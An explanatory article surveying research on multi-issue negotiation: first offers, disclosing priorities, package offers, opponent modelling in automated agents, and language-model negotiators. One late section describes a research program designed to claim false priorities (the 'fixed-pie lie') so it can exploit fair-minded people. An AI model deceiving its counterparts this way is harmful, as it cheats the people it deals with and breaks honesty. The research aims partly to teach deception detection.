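O'Connor also found that exchanging information helped people settle issues on which they could trade concessions, but that the outcome on compatible issues depended largely on the parties' first offers. A party that asks for what it really wants on a compatible issue makes agreement easy, but also reveals the shared interest to the other side.

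David Loschelder and his team studied this risk in *The first-mover disadvantage* (2014). When only price is at stake, making the first offer usually helps, because the final price tends to stay close to it. In two experiments, the researchers varied whether the opening offer covered only issues on which the parties disagreed or also revealed that they wanted the same outcome on one issue. Moving first helped when the offer covered only disputed issues, but hurt when it also revealed the shared preference. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *When to Make the First Move*, participants who revealed compatible interests made lower profits because the recipients got more concessions out of them.

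Suppose a job candidate opens by asking for a certain salary and a post in Boston. The recruiter also wants her in Boston, but says the post will be difficult to arrange and she will have to accept less money. O'Connor and Carnevale described this trick, which the candidate made possible by speaking first. In Loschelder's experiments, recipients of an opening offer who cared mainly about their own results were more likely to exploit the information it revealed than those who also cared about the other side's results.

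*The Information-anchoring model of first-offers* extends the argument to priorities. An opening offer pulls the final agreement towards it, but can also show the other side what the sender cares about most. Whether making the first offer helps depends on which effect is stronger.

The average effect of moving first is less worrying than these experiments suggest. *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker, Loschelder and colleagues, 2025) analysed 90 studies of first offers. In the eight studies where the issues allowed trades or included shared interests, the party that moved first did better by 0.28 standard deviations on average, but the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from a loss of 0.12 to a gain of 0.67. This estimate also covers many different opening offers, some of which may have revealed nothing useful, so it doesn't rule out that offers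 revealing useful information hurt the party making them.

### Ways to exchange information more safely

Asking for a ranking instead of values is one way to limit the risk. Gratch and colleagues observe that people can easily say which of two things they prefer, but have trouble saying by how much. A supplier can probably tell A at once whether price matters more to it than the delivery date, even if it has never calculated what a week's delay is worth.

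A ranking also gives the listener less to exploit, because it doesn't show how much she could demand in the trade. Learning it takes a manageable number of questions. Five issues can be ranked in 120 ways, but ten comparisons between pairs of issues are always enough to find the right order, and a negotiator looking for one good trade needs fewer.

The experiments don't show that people answer questions about rankings more honestly than questions about values. The fixed-pie lie is a false ranking, and most participants who read it accepted the offer that followed. Asking for a ranking makes the question easier for an honest party to answer, but does little to prevent lying.

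A could also disclose something minor and see whether B responds in kind. Suppose a trade on two small issues would gain her only 2 points. If she reveals her priorities on those issues, B can demand at most 2 points in return before she would rather not trade. If he gives a useful answer, she can go on to the issues that matter more. Thompson's results suggest that even one-sided disclosure can be enough to find a trade, but the information-dilemma experiments give A good reason to start small, especially if B has more experience.

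Disclosing a preference that B secretly shares is a poor choice for A, because he can demand a concession in return for something he wants anyway. On an issue where both might want the same outcome, A would do better to ask B which outcome he prefers before stating her own preference. But if neither is willing to speak first, they may settle on an outcome that neither wants.

The weakness of this approach is that B's answer may be false. If he says his priorities are the same as hers, he may be telling the truth or the fixed-pie lie. It is also unclear whether people reward honest disclosure. Gratch and colleagues conclude that negotiators expect information in return for their own, since only 56% accepted the offer from an opponent who gave none. But the acceptance rate was only two percentage points higher for the honest opponent, which did give information in return.

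A therefore needs a way to check what B tells her. The simplest is to ask directly about anything important. Rogers and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Maurice Schweitzer and Rachel Croson about the sale of a computer with a faulty hard drive. Sellers never revealed the fault to buyers who didn't ask about faults. They were much more likely to reveal it when buyers asked, although some lied.

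A direct question isn't enough if the reply doesn't answer it. The students who were selling land asked about the buyer's plans, but only 8% of those who heard a misleading but true reply about the past realised that the buyer planned commercial development. A seller who notices that the reply didn't answer the question can ask again and insist on a yes or no. The buyer must then tell the truth, lie or openly refuse to answer, and many people who are willing to palter dislike lying outright. Further experiments by Rogers and colleagues suggest that these people also find paltering harder to justify in response to a direct question.

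Gratch and colleagues propose another check, which is to offer the reverse of the deal the other side suggested. The man in their example could offer to take all the apples and leave the woman the oranges. If she liked all fruit equally, she wouldn't mind, but the oranges are worth nothing to her, so she has to accept a bad deal or go back on what she said. A's offer of (iii, i) would test B's false claim about issue 1 in the same way.

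They suggest this as a defence but didn't include it in their experiment. A refusal doesn't prove that a party lied, because an honest party may prefer one of the two deals for reasons that its ranking doesn't reveal. A must also be willing to honour the reverse offer if B accepts it.

If B deals with many people, A can ask the others what he told them. Gratch and colleagues note that a company that tells different customers different lies risks exposure if the customers compare what they were told. A can also compare what B says with what he offers. If he insists that issue 1 matters most to him but keeps giving way on it to gain ground on issue 2, she should doubt that claim.

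## Experiments on learning priorities from offers

A can learn something about B's priorities from his offers, even if neither mentions them. Suppose he opens by demanding option iii on both issues, which is worth 60 points to him. She can't tell his ranking from this, because he prefers option iii on both issues whichever he ranks first. But to make a concession, he has to choose an issue. The table shows what his new demand would be worth to him if he moved to the midpoint on one issue and held firm on the other.

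| B's new demand | If he ranks issue 2 first | If he ranks issue 1 first |
|---|---|---|
| (ii, iii) | 52 | 44 |
| (iii, ii) | 44 | 52 |

In either case, he loses 8 points by giving way on the issue that matters less to him and 16 by giving way on the other. If he gives way on issue 1 but not on issue 2, A can infer that issue 2 matters more to him. Yao, Brett and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-issue offers strategy and joint gains in negotiations*, describe this as comparing what the other side proposed with what it could have proposed.

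The comparison works best with package offers. If A and B discuss issue 1 by itself and B moves from option iii to ii, A learns only that he prefers iii, which she already assumed. If they settle issue 1 at the midpoint before turning to issue 2, they can no longer reach (i, iii).

It is also riskier to mislead with an offer than with a statement, because the other side may accept the offer. If B ranks issue 2 first but pretends otherwise by demanding (iii, ii), he risks getting 44 points when he could have asked for 52. The risk is small at this stage, however, because A would get only 20 points from (iii, ii) and B can be fairly sure that she will refuse. His later offers are better evidence of his priorities because she might accept them.

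Honest concessions can mislead her too. Schauer and colleagues found that people gave way sooner on issues with uncertain outcomes, although these issues were worth just as much on average. De Dreu (2014), in *Negotiating Deals and Settling Conflict Can Create Value for Both Sides*, adds that negotiators tend to underestimate what the other side's concessions cost it. If B reluctantly gives way on issue 2, A may decide that he never cared about it. She also has to judge which of two concessions is the larger. That is easy when both issues have three evenly spaced options, but a supplier who cuts its price by 3% and its delivery time by a week has not told the buyer which was harder. (Some computer negotiators rely on the same inference. In *Studying the impact of negotiation environments on negotiation teams' performance* (2016), a program adds up the opponent's early concessions on each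 issue and treats the issues with the smallest totals as the most important.)

### Finding the trade without understanding it

A and B may reach the best trade without inferring anything about each other. In 1966 the psychologist Harold Kelley described systematic concessions, in which a negotiator holds firm on high-priority issues and concedes slowly on the rest. If A follows this rule, she goes from (i, i) to (i, ii) and then to (i, iii). If B ranks issue 2 first and does the same, he goes from (iii, iii) to (ii, iii) and then to (i, iii). They have both arrived at the best trade by considering only their own points.

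Dean Pruitt and Steven Lewis observed a related method in 1975, which they called heuristic trial and error. As Yao and colleagues describe it, a negotiator tries out various packages that are worth about the same to her, watches how the other side reacts, and accepts a lower value only when she has run out of packages at the current one. A would proceed as follows if B ranked issue 2 first:

| A's offer | Worth to A | Worth to B | B's reply |
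|---|---|---|---|
| (i, i) | 60 | 12 | Refuses |
| (i, ii) | 52 | 28 | Refuses |
| (ii, i) | 44 | 20 | Refuses |
| (i, iii) | 44 | 44 | Accepts |

A would have offered the compromise, worth 36 points to her, only if B had rejected both of the 44-point packages. He would reject them if he ranked issue 1 first, since each would then be worth 28 to him. The two would then agree on the compromise, which is efficient in that case. The method therefore leads to a good agreement whichever issue B ranks first, even if A doesn't know which it is.

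This approach requires patience, because A skips the trade if she drops to 36 points as soon as B refuses (i, ii). It also requires a manageable number of packages. Two issues with three options each make nine packages, but five issues with five options each make 3,125, and an issue such as price may have no natural steps.

Pruitt later reported that some negotiators in his laboratory reached high joint gains in this way without gaining any insight into the other side's priorities. This may help explain why a misleading stereotype did so little harm in Bottom and Paese's experiment.

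### Package offers and joint gain

Studies that counted how often negotiators chose to make package offers had produced conflicting results. One found that pairs who made more package offers had higher joint gains, another found lower joint gains, and a third found no relationship. Yao and colleagues combined 42 samples from 25 papers, covering 1,728 pairs. All the pairs took part in simulated negotiations in which they could create joint gains. Some samples contributed to more than one row of the table.

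| Kind of offer counted | Samples | Correlation with joint gain |
|---|---|---|
| Package offers | 24 | 0.31 |
| Single-issue offers | 16 | −0.23 |
| Both kinds together | 18 | 0.03 |

The last row explains some of the earlier confusion, because researchers who counted all offers together were adding up two opposite relationships.

These are correlations, even where the original study was an experiment. Package offers might help people discover trades, but they may also result from understanding, because a pair that has already discovered a trade has to put two issues into the same offer to propose it. Yao and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by controlling for how much the parties told each other about their interests and how competitively they behaved. The correlation for package offers was still 0.31, so package offers don't seem to be just a by-product of open discussion.

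The correlation was similar in Western and non-Western samples. It was 0.09 in the seven samples of MBA students and 0.34 among undergraduates. Yao and colleagues suggest that MBA students may be more competitive. Single-issue offers were associated with lower joint gains in Western samples, but there was almost no association in the three non-Western ones.

In a few older experiments, researchers told some negotiators to make only package offers and others to settle one issue at a time, and those who made package offers did better. But negotiators who settle one issue at a time can hardly trade one issue for another, however much they know about each other's priorities. The experiments are therefore causal evidence that settling issues separately is harmful, but they don't show that anyone learned the other side's priorities from a package.

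### Negotiating without trust

Package offers might be especially useful to people who don't trust each other enough to discuss their priorities. An offer reveals something about a party's priorities, but it also protects that party because each concession depends on the rest of the package. If A offers (i, iii), B can't accept option iii on issue 2 and then reopen issue 1.

Yao and colleagues tested this idea with 96 Chinese senior managers, who negotiated in 48 pairs over the television rights to a cartoon. The parties could trade the number of broadcasts against the payment terms. They also had to agree on a price, on which they had opposing interests, and on a second cartoon that both wanted to include. Beforehand, the managers answered questions about how much they trusted people in negotiations. Afterwards, they rated how much each issue mattered to each side, and the researchers checked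 whether they had understood the relative importance of the two tradable issues.

On average, package offers made up 44% of offers. The share was about 6 percentage points lower for each additional point of trust on a seven-point scale. Managers who made more package offers understood the other side better (correlation 0.38), and pairs with better understanding had higher joint gains. After controlling for understanding, Yao and colleagues found no significant remaining link between package offers and joint gain.

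The timing of the offers suggests how the managers may have learned each other's priorities. Early packages usually didn't contain the right trade, presumably because each side was asking for what it wanted on every issue. The more successful pairs made more packages without the trade in the second quarter of the talks, and more packages with it in the last quarter. Over the whole negotiation, only packages with the trade correlated significantly with joint gain (0.37, compared with 0.16 for the others).

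The managers also took a short test of how they process information. They chose which of two pictures was more like a third. One choice counted as holistic, reflecting attention to how things relate to one another, and the other as analytic, reflecting attention to separate features. Package offers were associated with better understanding among holistic thinkers, but not among analytic ones. This makes some sense, because a person who looks at a package one issue at a time will miss what the other side has exchanged for what. But four sets of pictures are a rough measure of how someone thinks, and holistic thinkers did not reach noticeably better agreements overall.

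The study of managers was correlational, so Yao and colleagues ran a further study in which they assigned trust at random. In it, 138 Chinese first-year students negotiated in 69 pairs over an audio link for 15 minutes. The students had earlier filled in a questionnaire about their daily habits, and the researchers gave them invented descriptions of how their counterpart had answered it. Some read that the answers had been honest and direct, while others read that the counterpart had concealed or exaggerated some facts.

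The share of package offers was about 19 percentage points higher in the low-trust pairs, after allowing for the other tactics they used, so low trust seems to cause people to make more package offers. Average joint gain was almost identical, at 4.65 with low trust and 4.66 with high trust. Yao and colleagues conclude that low-trust negotiators can do as well as others in a different way. They also conclude that package offers helped these students both by improving their understanding and mechanically, as in trial and error.

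However, only the effect of trust on behaviour has experimental support here. The students decided for themselves how many package offers to make, so those who made more may simply have been better negotiators. In both studies, participants also reported their understanding of the other side's priorities after they had finished negotiating, so some may have worked them out from the agreement.

The mechanical route may also have been easier for the students than for the managers. The students chose from nine set options on each tradable issue, while the managers could choose any value in a range. Yao and colleagues suggest that trial and error works best when the options are few and distinct. The managers' results showed no sign that package offers worked without understanding.

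### What follows a package offer

The other side's reaction to an offer may matter as much as the offer. *Active Listening in Integrative Negotiation* (2024) analysed videos of 48 negotiations, divided into 17,120 thought units (short stretches of speech that each express one idea). Listeners responded to package offers with active listening, such as paraphrasing the speaker or asking for clarification, more often than chance would predict. After this sequence, negotiators made more statements of a kind that helps create value, such as further package offers, and fewer single-issue offers.

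Joint outcomes were higher in pairs that more often followed package offers with active listening. Neither package offers nor active listening was associated with higher joint outcomes on its own. The researchers found no evidence that active listening improved rapport or understanding of the other party, so learning what the speakers wanted may not explain the result. Active listening may instead keep a package under discussion long enough for the other side to improve it rather than reject it. That would fit trial and error, in which people can reach a good agreement without knowing why it is good. However, the researchers observed listening that happened naturally, so more capable negotiators may have both listened more and found better deals.

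### Offering a choice of packages

A can offer both of her 44-point packages at once and ask B which he prefers, instead of trying them one after the other. Negotiation researchers call such offers multiple equivalent simultaneous offers, or MESOs.

| Package | A | B, ranking issue 2 first | B, ranking issue 1 first |
|---|---|---|---|
| (i, iii) | 44 | 44 | 28 |
| (ii, i) | 44 | 20 | 28 |

If B ranks issue 2 first, he clearly prefers (i, iii). If he has the same priorities as A, he values the two packages equally, and both less than the compromise. So if B shows a clear preference for (i, iii), A can infer that a trade exists.

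B's choice alone is weaker evidence, because a B who doesn't care which package he gets may pick one at random. Suppose A initially thinks the two rankings are equally likely. If B picks (i, iii), A should be about 67% confident that he ranks issue 2 first, since a B with the other ranking would pick it half the time. To learn more, A has to ask how much better he thinks it is, or see whether he will sign it.

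Offering both packages can also help A interpret a refusal. If she offers only (i, iii) and B says no, she can't tell whether he ranks issue 1 first or has a fallback worth 48 points. If she offers both and B has a good fallback, he can refuse them and still say that (i, iii) is much closer to what he needs. A then knows to offer more and which issue to hold firm on.

In return, she reveals a good deal about her own priorities. If she tells B that the packages are worth the same to her, he learns that she would accept one step less on issue 1 for two steps more on issue 2. This gives him the ratio of her weights as well as their ranking. He can work out that (i, iii) is better for her than the compromise by the equivalent of one step on issue 2, and he may ask for part of that gain. She could hide the exact ratio by making the packages only roughly equal in value to her.

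The Program on Negotiation's *The Negotiator’s Dilemma* recommends this kind of offer as a way to create value without risking exploitation. Its example is a manager who wants to hire someone and most wants to limit remote work. She would be equally happy with any of three packages:

| Package | Salary | Remote days per week | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100,000 | 1 | 3 years |
| B | $95,000 | 1 | 2 years |
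| C | $90,000 | 2 | 1 year |

The candidate asked for up to three remote days and a one-year contract. He says he likes package B best but the salary is too low. The Program on Negotiation concludes that he is flexible about remote work and contract length, and cares more about salary.

The candidate's choice, however, shows that salary is not all that matters to him. Packages A and B differ only in salary and length, and he preferred B, which meant giving up $5,000 to shorten the contract from three years to two. He would not give up another $5,000 for a second remote day and a one-year contract. The manager can learn more from the packages he turned down than from his complaint about the salary, because almost any candidate would like more money.

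### How B could disguise his choice

Suppose that B ranks issue 2 first but doesn't want A to know. He could say that he prefers (ii, i), hoping that she will believe issue 1 matters most to him and eventually let him have (ii, iii), which is worth 52 points to him. But if she accepts his answer and signs (ii, i), he gets 20 points instead of the 44 he could have had. Let r be the probability that she holds him to his choice, and suppose that the trick otherwise always works. He then expects

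20r + 52(1 − r) = 52 − 32r

points, which is more than 44 only if r is below one quarter. A can therefore discourage this lie by making clear that he can have either package immediately. If she presents them as mere ideas for discussion, he risks much less by lying.

He could also claim not to care which package he gets. If she believes him and picks one at random, he gets 32 points on average. If she decides that no trade exists and proposes the compromise, he gets 36. Either way, he gets less than he would have by telling the truth.

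B is safer choosing (i, iii) but saying that it is only slightly better than the other package. He still gets the trade if she stops there, and she has less reason to think that she can demand more in return. So the choice between packages gives B a reason to be honest about which one he prefers, but little reason to be honest about how strongly he prefers it. A candidate who picks his favourite package and then complains about the salary may also be understating how much he prefers it.

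### What happened when people offered a choice

The main experiments on these offers point to benefits that have little to do with learning priorities. *Multiple Equivalent Simultaneous Offers (MESOs) Reduce the Negotiator Dilemma* (Leonardelli, Gu and colleagues, 2019) reports six experiments that compared a choice of packages with a single package as the opening offer. Negotiators who offered a choice got better results for themselves. Recipients saw the choice as a more sincere attempt to reach an agreement and made less aggressive counteroffers, so the opening offer had a stronger influence on the outcome. They also considered negotiators who offered a choice more cooperative.

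Leonardelli and colleagues also report higher joint outcomes, which they attribute to the recipient's starting point. Suppose B ranks issue 2 first. If A offers him one of her two 44-point packages at random, it is worth either 44 or 20 points to him, an average of 32. If she offers both, he can always choose one worth 44. The talks then start from a more valuable package, even if A learns nothing from his choice.

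Offering a choice of packages may show the sender what the recipient values, as the usual advice holds, and the arithmetic for A and B shows how this could work. But perceived sincerity and a better starting point could explain the benefits even if the sender inferred nothing about the recipient's priorities.

The evidence on joint gain is less consistent than the evidence that the sender benefits. Yao and colleagues describe the effects on joint gain across the six experiments as largely mixed. According to the Program on Negotiation, recipients who had a choice of offers gained slightly less than those who received a single offer. If a sender does better mainly because the recipient makes softer counteroffers, much of the benefit comes at the recipient's expense. Senders did about as well with two packages as with three, and a longer list might overwhelm the recipient.

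### First offers on several issues

An opening offer also influences the outcome less when the parties are negotiating more than a price. In Petrowsky and colleagues' meta-analysis of 90 studies, the size of the opening demand accounted for about 45% of the variation in results when the parties' interests were strictly opposed, but about 18% when they could trade concessions or had compatible issues.

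The advantage of moving first also looks smaller with more issues. It was 0.55 standard deviations in studies with one issue and 0.21 in studies with three or more, although the difference could be due to chance. The overall advantage of 0.42 may be too high, because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. One correction for this reduced it to almost nothing, and another reduced it to 0.10.

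Petrowsky and colleagues then ran two experiments in which a total of 2,121 participants played buyers responding to a seller's prearranged opening offer. One experiment dealt with the price of a pharmaceutical plant, and the other dealt with several terms in the sale of a café. More ambitious openings again brought less benefit when there were several issues. Ambitious offers also annoy recipients and make talks more likely to fail, but these harms were smaller too when there were several issues. The earlier studies don't show how often an ambitious package leads to failure, because all seven that measured failed talks involved a single issue.

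One possible reason for the weaker effect is that an offer on several issues shows the recipient what the sender wants, though how much it shows depends on the offer. If A opens with (i, i), B learns which options she prefers but not which issue matters more to her. If she opens with (i, ii), her concession on the second issue reveals that the first matters more to her. Few researchers have examined whether recipients notice such differences and use them. Only 11 of the 90 studies measured any of the psychological processes that might explain the effects of a first offer.

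## Computer negotiators that estimate the other side's priorities

Researchers have to ask people what they believe about the other side's priorities, and the answers may not match what guided their offers. A computer negotiator that estimates those priorities stores its estimate as numbers, so an experimenter who knows the true priorities can check it after every offer. The experimenter can also repeat a negotiation thousands of times with one thing changed.

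Researchers have entered many such programs in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), which began in 2010. In its two-party negotiations, the programs take turns to make package offers until one accepts or the deadline passes. They can't talk, and without an agreement each gets its fallback. Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa (2025), in *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations*, give the usual formula for what a package ω is worth to a party:

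u(ω) = Σⱼ wⱼ · eⱼ(ωⱼ)

Here wⱼ is the weight of issue j, and eⱼ is the rating, from 0 to 1, of each option on that issue. The weights add up to 1. A's weights are 2/3 on issue 1 and 1/3 on issue 2, and she rates options i, ii and iii at 1, 0.6 and 0.2 on both. The trade (i, iii) is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.2 = 0.73 to her, which is 44 of a possible 60 points. An opponent model is a program's running estimate of the other side's weights and ratings.

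### Counting what stays the same

The simplest opponent models, known as frequency models, count how often the other side repeats its choices. They assume that it offers its favourite options most often and is slowest to move on the issues it cares about most, so they raise an issue's weight whenever the other side leaves that issue unchanged from one offer to the next.

Suppose A's program starts with equal weights, adds 0.1 to the weight of each issue that B leaves unchanged, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

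| B's offer | Estimated weight of issue 1 | Estimated weight of issue 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (iii, iii) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (ii, iii) | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| (i, iii) | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| (i, iii) again | 0.43 | 0.57 |

If B ranks issue 2 first, his true weights are 1/3 and 2/3, so the program gets the ranking right. But the estimated weights depend on the arbitrary choice of 0.1. And when B repeats an offer, as in the last row, the program counts both issues as unchanged and moves the estimate back towards equality, although he has revealed nothing new.

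Some programs compare blocks of offers instead of single offers, as in *Deep Learnable Strategy Templates for Multi-Issue Bilateral Negotiation* (2022). The competition program in *ChargingBoul* (2025) updates its frequency model with every offer it receives and uses the model later in the negotiation to decide when to concede.

### Updating over possible rankings

A can't tell from a simple count how confident she should be. In 2008 Koen Hindriks and Dmytro Tykhonov proposed a Bayesian method that measures this confidence. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) explains that their program starts with a finite list of weights and option ratings that the opponent might have, gives each possibility a probability, and revises the probabilities after every offer.

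Suppose the list has only two entries, B ranking issue 2 first and B ranking issue 1 first, and A starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. She assumes that B will hold firm on issue 2 in any given offer with probability 0.8 if he ranks it first, and 0.3 if he doesn't. If he then holds firm on it once, the probability that he ranks it first becomes

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.73.

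If he holds firm again, A repeats the calculation with 0.73 in place of 0.5 and gets 0.88. If he had given way on issue 2 in his first offer, the probability would have fallen to 0.22.

The estimates depend on the assumed probabilities, 0.8 and 0.3, being accurate. Suppose B ranks issue 1 first, but his manager has told him to leave issue 2 until last, so he holds firm on it in eight offers out of ten. After those ten, A's program assigns a 99.5% probability to his ranking issue 2 first, and more offers in the same pattern would raise it further. The calculation also treats each offer as independent evidence, so B can raise the estimate from 0.73 to 0.88 just by repeating an offer.

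A full program also has to make some assumption of this kind. *MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent* (2019) uses a Bayesian method that assumes the opponent concedes at a roughly constant rate, and describes this as a mild requirement compared with those of other methods. The assumption can still produce a wrong estimate. If B moves from (iii, iii) to (ii, iii), he gives up 8 points if he ranks issue 2 first and 16 if he ranks issue 1 first. A program that assumes he gives up about 8 points per offer will infer that he ranks issue 2 first. But B could make the same offer if he ranks issue 1 first and is in a hurry.

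The list of possibilities also grows quickly with the number of issues. Ten issues have more than 3.6 million possible rankings, even before the program considers how strong each preference is. An estimate based only on offers leaves out anything the parties say. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) extends Hindriks and Tykhonov's method by adding a language model.

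### From an estimate to an offer

A program with an opponent model can set a target score for its own side, list the packages worth that much, and offer the one with the highest estimated value to the other side. If the target for A's program is 44 points, the options are (i, iii) and (ii, i). Given a 0.88 probability that B ranks issue 2 first, their expected values to him are about 42 and 21 points, so the program offers (i, iii).

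In this small example the estimate hardly matters. If B ranks issue 1 first, both packages are worth 28 to him, so (i, iii) is the better choice at any probability above zero. Accuracy matters more when A could concede on any of several issues with little loss to herself, because a wrong estimate would lead her to concede on one that B doesn't care about.

*The current state of automated negotiation theory* (2020), a literature review, describes programs that also estimate which offers the opponent will accept, or when its deadline is. Estimating the deadline can help a program judge whether stalling would work. By 2016 there were enough methods of modelling opponents in two-party negotiations that a survey of them by Tim Baarslag and three colleagues ran to 50 pages.

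### A strong competitor with no opponent model

In 2022 Dave de Jonge introduced a program that raised doubts about how much this modelling achieves in the competition. MiCRO, short for "Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers", has no information about the other side's priorities and doesn't estimate them. It lists all possible packages from best to worst for itself and starts at the top. It moves to the next package only if the opponent has made at least as many different offers as MiCRO has. Otherwise it repeats one of its earlier offers at random. It accepts any offer that is at least as good for it as the worst one it would currently make, provided the offer is no worse than its fallback.

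Suppose A and B both use MiCRO, A goes first, and B ranks issue 2 highest. A offers (i, i), B offers (iii, iii), A offers (i, ii) and B offers (ii, iii). Each then moves on to the packages worth 44 points to it. Only (i, iii) is worth 44 points to both, and they agree on it as soon as either offers it. If B ranks issue 1 highest instead, they reject each other's 44-point packages and settle on the compromise. Both outcomes are efficient. MiCRO works much like the trial and error that some people use in the laboratory, except that it never skips a package.

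According to Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues, MiCRO consistently beat leading programs from earlier competitions in de Jonge's experiments. It came ninth of 19 when it entered the competition in 2022, and second of 15 in 2023. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues adapted it for three-party negotiations, where it makes a new offer only if both of the others have kept pace. They tested it against three past winners, all of which used opponent modelling or machine learning. The programs negotiated in ten test scenarios from the 2015 competition, in every combination and every role, for a total of 1,200 negotiations.

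| Program | Average score, counting failures | Average score when it reached agreement | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiCRO | 81.4 | 87.5 | 93% |
| AgreeableAgent2018 | 80.5 | 81.7 | 98% |
| PonPoko | 79.6 | 88.1 | 90% |
| Atlas3 | 75.8 | 76.5 | 99% |

The scores are on a scale from 0 to 100. MiCRO's lead over AgreeableAgent2018 is small enough that it could be due to chance. When two parties used MiCRO, the third did best by using it too. But when one party used MiCRO and another used PonPoko, the third did worse with MiCRO than with any of the other three programs.

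De Jonge concluded that the usual test negotiations may be too simple to show what a sophisticated opponent model can do. He offers MiCRO as a benchmark, not as a program for practical use. The tests suit MiCRO because each issue has a fixed set of options, so it can list every package, and because computers can exchange a great many offers before the deadline. People couldn't work through thousands of packages, so knowing the other side's priorities would save them far more time.

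The tournament also compares whole programs, which differ both in how fast they concede and in whether they model the opponent. AgreeableAgent2018 and Atlas3 nearly always reached agreement but gained less from it, so they may have conceded too easily. To measure what an opponent model contributes, researchers would have to run the same program with and without it. The scores measure only what each program won for itself, not joint gain.

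### A program that misstates its own priorities

A program with accurate information about the other side's priorities can use it to deceive as well as to trade. Gratch and colleagues designed one to exploit people who want a fair deal and hold the fixed-pie belief. For each ranking of the issues it could claim as its own, the program works out which agreement would look efficient and equally good for both sides. It then claims the ranking whose agreement is actually worth most to it. Gratch and colleagues used this search to arrive at the fixed-pie lie, in which the liar claims to have the same priorities as the other side. They cite a proof that copying the other side's ranking is the best choice if all the issues can be divided into the same number of parts.

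For example, suppose there are five issues that the parties can divide in any proportion. They are worth 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points to a program, and 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to a person. If both sides reveal their true priorities, each can take the two issues worth most to it and half of the middle one, for 10.5 points. If the program instead reports the person's point values as its own, there seem to be only 15 points to divide, and 7.5 each looks fair. The program can then offer the person all of the issue worth 5 points to them and five eighths of the one worth 4, for a total of 7.5. It keeps everything else, which is worth 12.75 points to it. Compared with the honest split, the person loses 3 points and the program gains 2.25.

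Gratch and colleagues calculated the results for all 14,400 pairs of rankings over five issues. A negotiator that already knew the other side's ranking never did worse by lying than by being honest.

A computer negotiator usually has to find out the other side's priorities first. Gratch and colleagues assume that people answer honestly but expect some information in return. Their program therefore asks which of two issues matters more, choosing the question that most limits how badly its final offer could turn out. In one version, it replies to each answer by claiming the same preference. In another, it makes whatever statement would be least useful to the other side. Lying too early is risky. For example, a program that claims to love apples may then learn that the person likes them least, and it has to take the apples or admit the lie.

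The researchers simulated a five-issue negotiation between parties with opposite rankings. The program asked between one and ten questions before making a single final offer. The simulated person always told the truth and accepted any offer that seemed fair. Both dishonest versions did better than an honest program after a few questions, and the version that always claimed to agree did best once it knew the full ranking. At some points, however, the honest program did better.

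In the researchers' experiment with real people, participants read a scripted conversation. The full program negotiated only with simulated people, who never asked questions or compared its statements with its offers. Gratch and colleagues wanted to use such programs to teach students to detect deception.

### Language models that negotiate in words

Negotiators built on large language models can ask the other side what it wants, but they may do so less often than people. *LLM Rationalis* (2025) found that 30% of human strategies involved active listening and empathetic probing, compared with under 5% for each model tested, including GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini.

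The models can still infer priorities from what the other side says and offers. In *Mind or Message*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well models from two unnamed families do this in 160 negotiations. Each negotiation had five issues with five options each, including one compatible issue. The models reached agreement 96% of the time, and their conversations read like competent bargaining. The next table compares their agreements with the average of all the packages that both sides would have accepted.

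| | Language models | Random acceptable package |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient agreements | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Share of possible joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% |
| Best outcome reached on the compatible issue | 23.4% | 24.8% |

Only the difference in joint value was larger than chance could explain. The models lost 19.5% of the value when told to describe their priorities truthfully and 21.6% when free to mislead, so dishonesty wasn't the main cause of the loss.

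After each negotiation, Li and colleagues also asked a model to name the other side's top priority. It was right 51% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Its stated confidence was almost the same whether it was right or wrong.

To see where the errors came from, the researchers showed the model the same transcripts but cast it as an outsider with its own table of points. It was right 67% of the time when its own priorities matched those of the party it was judging, and 52% of the time on identical transcripts when its priorities were reversed. People make the same mistake of using their own priorities as a guide to someone else's. One model made all of these judgments, so other models might be less prone to this mistake.

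#### Knowing the priorities without profiting from them

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a language model is told the other side's priorities and doesn't have to guess them. They had Qwen3-235B play both the buyer and the seller of a car, with ten terms to settle. In some negotiations, one or both sides received a ranked summary of the other's preferences. The researchers ran 100 negotiations of each kind. In the table, 0 is a party's walk-away point and 1 is its best possible outcome.

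| Who received the other side's priorities | Buyer's result | Seller's result | Total | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

The total rose slightly with more information, but a seller who knew the buyer's priorities did worse than one who didn't. In its written reasoning, the model often named the buyer's priorities correctly early on, so it hadn't ignored the information. But it then tended to give the buyer what he wanted without asking for enough in return. Sellers who gave up their preferred car model or interior, for example, got almost the same price as sellers who didn't. The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

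In a second experiment, the researchers required both sides to state, before every offer, what they would concede and what they wanted in return. This didn't bring agreements any closer to efficiency. When both sides knew each other's priorities, more negotiations ended without a deal under this requirement (20%) than without it (13%). One side could offer a sensible trade, but the other would answer with a different trade that didn't fit it. Without the requirement, knowing each other's priorities reduced the average distance from an efficient agreement from 0.084 to 0.053.

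#### Stronger models and better preparation

Some models do much better than this. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, had 13 language models negotiate a job offer with several issues, each against a copy of itself. They compared the models with 23 pairs of students on MBA negotiation courses, who realised 87% of the possible joint gain on average. They also gave the models a module that runs privately before each message. It records both sides' offers and rates how much each issue seems to matter to the other side, then plans which concessions to trade.

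| Model | Share of possible joint gain | With the module |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95% | 95% |
| Grok 3 | 85% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 86% |

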